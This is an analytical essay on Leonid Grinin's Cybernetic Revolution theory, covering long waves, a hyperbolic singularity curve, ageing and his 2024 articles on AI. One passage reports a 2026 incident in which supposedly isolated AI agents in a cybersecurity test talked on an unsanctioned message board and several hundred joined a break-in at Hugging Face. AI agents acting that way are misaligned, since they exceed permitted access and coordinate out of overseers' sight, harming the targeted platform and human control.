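Grinin and his co-authors expect ageing to create both the need for new medicine and the money to develop it. Using United Nations projections, they forecast a billion people over 65 by 2030, and almost 50 times as many people over 80 in 2075 as in 1950. Workers will be scarce and pensions expensive, so governments will want people to be fit enough to work 10 or 15 years longer. Pension funds and health budgets will provide capital and customers for new medicine. Later in the century, they expect ageing to slow innovation instead, because older people are more conservative and less interested in new things.

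This plausibly explains why demand for medicine will rise, but demand alone does not produce a breakthrough. People have long wanted a cure for dementia, for example, and there still isn't one.

The waves are a weaker foundation. Grinin and colleagues acknowledge that most mainstream economists deny that the waves exist and that several statistical tests have failed to find them, but they cite work by Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel that found them in world economic output from 1870 to 2007, at the usual 5 per cent level of statistical significance. That period covers fewer than three waves of 50 years. Even those who accept the waves disagree about when they began. Leo Nefiodow, who had named health as the leading sector of the sixth wave long before the Grinins did, thinks that wave began in the late 1990s.

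In the paper's second scenario, the final phase starts in the 2040s instead, the sixth wave is weaker, and a seventh probably follows. In the main scenario, the seventh wave is weak or never comes, because better economic management and an older population end the whole cycle.

### A curve from 40,000 BCE

In the 2007 article, Grinin's curve of history ran to infinity. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev fitted an equation to it in *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (2020), again in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. They set out the data and working in an expanded version, *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (2022).

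The data are the phases of Grinin's four production principles, his major stages of production. The authors treat the start of each phase as one technological transition and define the rate of growth as one divided by the length of the phase in years. The first hunter-gatherer phase lasted 10,000 years, which gives 0.0001 transitions a year. The phase from 1955 to 1995 lasted 40 years, which gives 0.025, or 250 times as many. They then fit a hyperbola:

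y = C / (t₀ − t)

Here y is the rate of growth in year t, C is a constant and t₀ is the "singularity", the year in which the formula gives an infinite rate. When the rate doubles, the speed at which it rises quadruples.

With the 19 completed phases alone, the best fit has C = 1.55 and a singularity in 2018. Adding the four phases that Grinin's theory predicts for 1995 to 2080 raises C to 3.32 and moves the singularity to 2106. The graphs give an R² of 0.98 for both fits (1 is a perfect match), while the abstracts give 0.99. The abstract of *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* on HSE's website places the singularity in the "early 21st century", but the paper's highlights give 2106. The abstract may refer to the first calculation, or "21st" may be a slip for "22nd".

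The second equation produces these values:

| Year | Years before 2106 | Transitions per year | Time between transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 200 | 0.017 | 60 years |
| 2006 | 100 | 0.033 | 30 years |
| 2056 | 50 | 0.066 | 15 years |
| 2096 | 10 | 0.33 | 3 years |
| 2105 | 1 | 3.3 | less than 4 months |

Every time the remaining years halve, the rate doubles. An exponential curve would double at regular intervals instead.

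The simple equation for 2018 fits less well than the R² suggests. The fitted version raises the remaining time to the power 0.9, and the authors drop this exponent because it is close to 1. This makes a large difference over 40,000 years. The first phase lasts 10,000 years in the data, but the curve implies about 8,900 years with the exponent and about 25,800 without it. In the 2106 version the exponent is 0.98, so dropping it matters much less.

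Grinin and his co-authors do not expect infinite growth. They interpret the singularity as a point by which the curve must have changed shape. Korotayev had already interpreted it this way in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) and rejected the explosion of progress that the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts. In the joint forecast, progress speeds up from the 2030s, starts to slow late in the century and stays slower after 2106.

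Grinin and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to ageing and the end of population growth, and point to Japan, where older people prefer saving to spending. They think an older society may give up ever-rising consumption and stop measuring success by economic output. They also expect automatic systems to steer behaviour with rewards and penalties, much as car insurers charge careful drivers less.

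### Does the choice of events produce the curve?

Periods that shrink by a constant percentage always give a hyperbola, whatever the periods contain. Suppose a historian divides 200 years into periods of 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and so on. At the start of each period, the time left is twice the period's length, so the rate (1 divided by the length) equals 2 divided by the time left, which is a hyperbola. Grinin's phases shrink by about 27 per cent on average, which is why they fit a hyperbola so well.

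The dates are flexible, as they were in 2007, and Grinin and colleagues rounded many of the older ones for the calculation. In the 2017 paper, they date the three phases of the Agrarian Revolution in two ways. The calculations use the lengths in one table, 2,700, 2,300 and 1,500 years, which shrink as the theory requires. Another table gives 3,000, 3,500 and 2,000 years, which makes the middle phase the longest.

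The authors do not answer this objection directly, but they offer three kinds of support for their dates. One is that the phases keep similar proportions in all four production principles, which they say "cannot be accidental". But Grinin forecast most of the fourth principle from the proportions of the earlier three, so the fourth cannot confirm the pattern. The four extra points that move the singularity by 88 years come from the same forecasts.

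They also compare their curve with two lists of turning points that other researchers compiled. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov's list gives a singularity in 2027, and a list by Theodore Modis and Kurzweil gives 2029, both with fits above 99.8 per cent. This is better evidence, because Grinin did not choose those events. But the lists overlap heavily with his for the last 40,000 years, as the authors point out. Panov also starts new periods with farming, the first industrial revolution around 1500, steam and electricity in 1830, and the information revolution in 1950. Historians who agree on which events were important tend to produce similar curves, and most people know of more important events in recent centuries than in the Stone Age.

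Population is the most independent check because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of turning points. Grinin and colleagues find a correlation of 0.93 between their rate of growth and estimates of world population. A link is plausible, since a larger population has more potential inventors, but any two series that rise steeply towards the present will correlate strongly. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted almost the same equation to world population from 1 CE to 1958. Their curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026, but the real population stopped following it decades before that date.

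## Writing on artificial intelligence and ageing, 2022 to 2026

Grinin's forecasts brought him some notice outside his own circle in January 2022. In *The head of the International Economic Forum included Leonid E. Grinin* (2022), Uchitel announced on his journals' website that he and Anton Grinin were on a list of 50 "foremost global thinkers and opinion-makers". The title misnames the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual Davos meeting and whose head at the time was its founder, Klaus Schwab.

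The list is real and names the 50 people whom Schwab and his co-author Thierry Malleret interviewed between June and November 2021 for *The Great Narrative for a Better Future*, a book about the world after the pandemic. They write that thousands of others would have qualified and admit "a degree of arbitrariness" in their choice. The annex also lists people much better known than the two Grinins, such as Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of gene editing, and the philosopher Peter Singer. The Forum's press release, *Klaus Schwab Releases “The Great Narrative” As Sequel To “The Great Reset”* (2022), named 16 of the 50, but neither Grinin. Schwab and Malleret thought the Grinins worth hearing, but the list is not a prize, and no outside panel assessed the Grinins' work.

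Grinin also contributed to a Russian project linked to the Club of Rome, the international group that commissioned *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a warning about the growth of population and industry. In 2023 Springer published *Reconsidering the Limits to Growth*, which its subtitle calls a report to the Russian Association of the Club of Rome. But Grinin, Korotayev and Sergey Malkov called it "A Russian Report to the Club of Rome" in the title of an article that year. In one chapter, *Global Aging*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2023) ask how to turn ageing from a problem into a driver of development. In another, Grinin and his co-authors say they would prefer a future society built on cooperation rather than competition, as long as it preserves privacy and individual initiative.

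### AI as an engine

In 2024 Leonid and Anton Grinin wrote a two-part article on AI with Igor Grinin of Volgograd State Technical University. The parts appeared in March and September in *Social Evolution & History*, which Leonid edits. Igor's author page on the journals' website lists no other work. The Russian Science Foundation paid for the research through a grant to forecast the development of the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China.

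In the first part of *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024) sort existing definitions of AI into three groups. Some compare its results with those of human intelligence, some stress its ability to learn, and others describe it as hardware and software that solves problems and helps to make decisions. Drawing on the theory of the Cybernetic Revolution, the Grinins define AI as a universal technology that forms part of almost every self-managing system (their term for the more advanced self-regulating systems), much as an engine forms part of a car or tractor. An engine doesn't determine what every machine does, and they think some self-managing systems, including medical and genetic ones, will work on other principles.

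This makes AI one component of the coming breakthrough rather than its cause, which fits the theory that medicine will lead it. The comparison works well for a self-driving car but less well for a general-purpose model that can write code, read a medical scan and control a robot, because such a model performs most of the task and the equipment around it is the replaceable part.

The Grinins define general AI as a system that can do most of the tasks a person can do, and they are unsure whether anyone can build one. They call it "still far away" and give no date, but they also write that ChatGPT and similar models have brought it much closer than many specialists expected. Their list of requirements, adapted from a business website, includes foresight and practical wisdom, which they note are rare in people too. It also includes motor skills such as taking keys out of a pocket, so a general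 AI would need a body.

In March 2024 Grinin and his colleagues argued that the world was near the end of the modernization phase, the lull before the expected breakthrough. They cited slower growth in computing markets and disappointing progress with self-driving cars. They also argued that technology companies had turned to generative AI partly because so many people already had phones and internet access. This explains why investors would act during the supposed lull, which the earlier theory did not. It also makes the theory harder to test, because slow progress can be taken as evidence of the lull and a sudden advance as a response to it.

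### Who controls the tool

The second part is mainly about the dangers of AI. Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024) argue that society should control the people who own and commission AI, because AI itself is only a tool. They write that no non-human intelligence is an independent actor, and they believe none ever will be. They quote the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter's fear that AI will become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches, and they call this "technological hysteria". In their view, such fears distract from the real danger that governments, intelligence services, large corporations and "globalists" will use AI to gain power over everyone else. They also think that companies and financiers encourage excitement about AI to raise share prices.

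The weakest part of this is the claim about "globalists", whom the Grinins describe as a group of powerful people who want to enslave humanity. They name no members of the group and offer no evidence of a common plan. People who use the word this way often have Schwab in mind, and two of the three authors had helped with his book less than three years earlier.

Their more specific warnings are better. Whoever chooses a chatbot's training text can make the chatbot a tool for propaganda or censorship. Users may stop checking its answers and start copying its style. Political campaigns and companies can use language models to work out how a group of voters or buyers thinks, track changes in its opinions and adjust their messages to suit.

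The Grinins also want scientists to stop research on reading thoughts. They describe an experiment in which a person lies in a brain scanner for up to 15 hours and listens to podcasts while a program learns to match brain activity with the words. The program can then turn new brain activity into text that gives the rough meaning, but not the exact words, of what the person heard or imagined. This is a real threat to privacy, although a method that needs hours of cooperation in a scanner is far from secret surveillance.

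The sourcing is careless in places. The Grinins present a Canadian study called "Thought Cloning" as a further step towards mind-reading, but for it they cite a University of Texas news item about the scanner experiment. They acknowledge making wide use of a Telegram channel. They also assert, without evidence, that more serious side effects of Covid-19 vaccines will keep emerging for years.

They want governments to set limits early, because it is easier to relax a rule than to impose one later. They propose:

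- restrictions on the development and training of AI, including the use of copyrighted work
- transparent algorithms
- measures to break up monopolies
- safety rules like those for chemicals and medicines
- teaching in technical skills for students of every subject.

They judge existing rules on AI mostly by whether anyone will obey them. They dismiss UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics as a declaration that nobody intends to follow, and call the White House's 2022 principles "extremely insufficient" because government agencies themselves break them. They welcome the European Union's AI Act as an important step.

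But most of these proposals would give more work to governments, which the Grinins count among the main threats. The Grinins cite a planned Chinese rule against AI whose training data contains more than 5 per cent "illegal and harmful" content. They ask how a country can limit generative AI without making the state stronger, but do not answer the question.

A deeper problem with the main argument is that a tool can act in ways that neither its owner nor its customer wants. The Grinins define self-managing systems as ones that work mostly without human intervention and sometimes make complex decisions. Anyone who forecasts a world full of such systems can't simply assume that their owners will control them.

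In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. The Grinins could reply that people built and ran the agents, and California has since sued OpenAI. That supports their view of who is responsible, but not their view of control, because no customer ordered the attack.

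Grinin and colleagues partly allow for this. They accept that AI will sometimes go wrong, as machines do, and say it is better to limit what it can do because nobody can calculate its more distant consequences. Such limits are sensible, but they address a fear of AI itself better than a fear of its owners.

### Ageing and the "cybernetic society"

In May 2024, Uchitel announced a Springer book, *Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2024), the theory's fullest statement so far. In their 2017 paper, they had argued that ageing will first drive medical technology and later slow innovation, and the book extends this argument to the beginning of the 22nd century. They expect people aged 65 and over to outnumber children under five by more than two to one by 2050. In such a population, robots can help where there are too few young workers, and AI can constantly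 monitor people's health.

Grinin and his co-authors call the resulting order a "cybernetic society". It would have a stable population, a very large proportion of older people and a permanent "medical-biotechnological environment" to look after everyone's health. In daily life, Komlosy (2025) writes in *What Could Happen in the Next One Hundred Years?*, people would constantly hand over data, and programs would supervise their health, bodies and behaviour. Government would probably rely more on data analysis and less on democratic compromise. The authors warn about these dangers and suggest pausing or restricting some research while the technology is still developing.

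Komlosy, of the University of Vienna, admires the detail of the forecast but doubts that the revolution must happen as predicted. She criticises parts of the book for "technological solutionism", meaning too much faith that technology will solve social problems, and for too little attention to unintended consequences and public resistance. She also says that regulation often speeds up a technology instead of restraining it. She asks whether a long, protected and monitored life might deprive people of their freedom, even without the fusion of humans and machines that the authors reject.

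Goldstone (2025), in *Review of ‘Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging’*, doubts that democracy would survive if only the rich could afford much longer lives. He also asks whether automation will free people to care for the old or societies will leave that care to robots.

Harper (2026), a longer review in *The Cybernetic Revolution*, is mostly a summary but shows how the theory has changed. The patent comparison now extends to 2020. The older fields, which were supposed to be giving way to medicine and computing, declined until 2005, recovered for about ten years and then fell again, so the change was less steady than the theory suggests. Harper also gives two starting dates for the first stage of history, 50,000 years ago in a list and 40,000 in a table, and only 40,000 fits the proportions behind Grinin's forecasts.

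In Harper's reading of the book, networks of self-managing systems will be "beyond human control". This is hard to reconcile with the AI article of September 2024, in which two of the book's three authors insist that AI will always remain a tool in human hands.

All three reviews appeared in journals that Grinin co-edits, and Goldstone and Harper had praised an earlier book of his. Komlosy's review is the most useful because of its criticisms. None of the three is a review of the AI articles.

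The ageing of the world's population is a much safer forecast than anything the authors infer from it. Ageing may create customers for new technology, but it hasn't determined where people invent it. Japan already has more people over 65 than under 15, as Goldstone notes, yet in 2026 the strongest AI models come from the United States and the best open ones from China, both younger countries.

Grinin's latest journal articles are about Africa, a much younger part of the world. His author page, *Grinin, Leonid*, lists one on modernization and instability in African countries (November 2025, with Anton) and another on modernization as a cause of revolutionary unrest, in history and in Africa today (May 2026). He was already writing about revolutions several years earlier, publishing "Revolutions and Historical Process" in one of his journals in 2018 and an article with the same title in the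 other in 2019.

### The forecasts beside AI in late 2026

Several of the 2024 forecasts were too cautious. In a note to the first article, Grinin and his colleagues thought it unlikely that a wide range of buyers would pay for chatbots. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to Fortune (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, December 2026). Grinin and his colleagues also had "serious doubts" about a plan for Microsoft to spend $100 billion on a computing cluster for OpenAI by 2028. Microsoft's capital spending for 2026 is about $170 billion, according to Fortune (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, October 2026). That spending is not for a single cluster, but it shows that the sum was realistic.

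The second article gives more precise dates. The Grinins expected personal assistants far better than Siri or Alexa to be everywhere in "a decade or two", that is, between 2034 and 2044. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without being asked. Such agents are not yet everywhere, but they gained these abilities about eight years before 2034.

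The Grinins also thought that AI's effect on programmers would take decades. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. This technical change came much faster than the Grinins expected, but it does not yet show that programmers as a group have lost work or pay, which is what they forecast.

Their best forecast was about employment. They rejected claims that AI would replace 30 to 50 per cent of jobs by 2030 and expected it to start as an assistant. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). They also expected less skilled specialists to suffer first. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found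 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This fits the forecast if youth is a fair guide to inexperience, although studies in other countries show more mixed results.

It is too early to judge the forecasts that AI will threaten drivers' jobs within 30 years and that replacing teachers will take at least several decades, or the central forecast, that self-regulating systems will begin their breakthrough in medicine in the 2030s. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is the last stage of testing before approval, which the lead investigator hopes will come in three to four years, around 2030 (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*, September 2026). The trial seems to be only weak support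 for the central forecast, because a drug is not a self-regulating system and because progress in AI came first and medicine then made use of it.

AI has advanced faster in fields that don't require clinical trials. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. If this is the start of the breakthrough the Grinins forecast, it came several years earlier than they expected and began in computing. They could reply that it belongs to the modernization phase, but they had described that phase as having few basic inventions.
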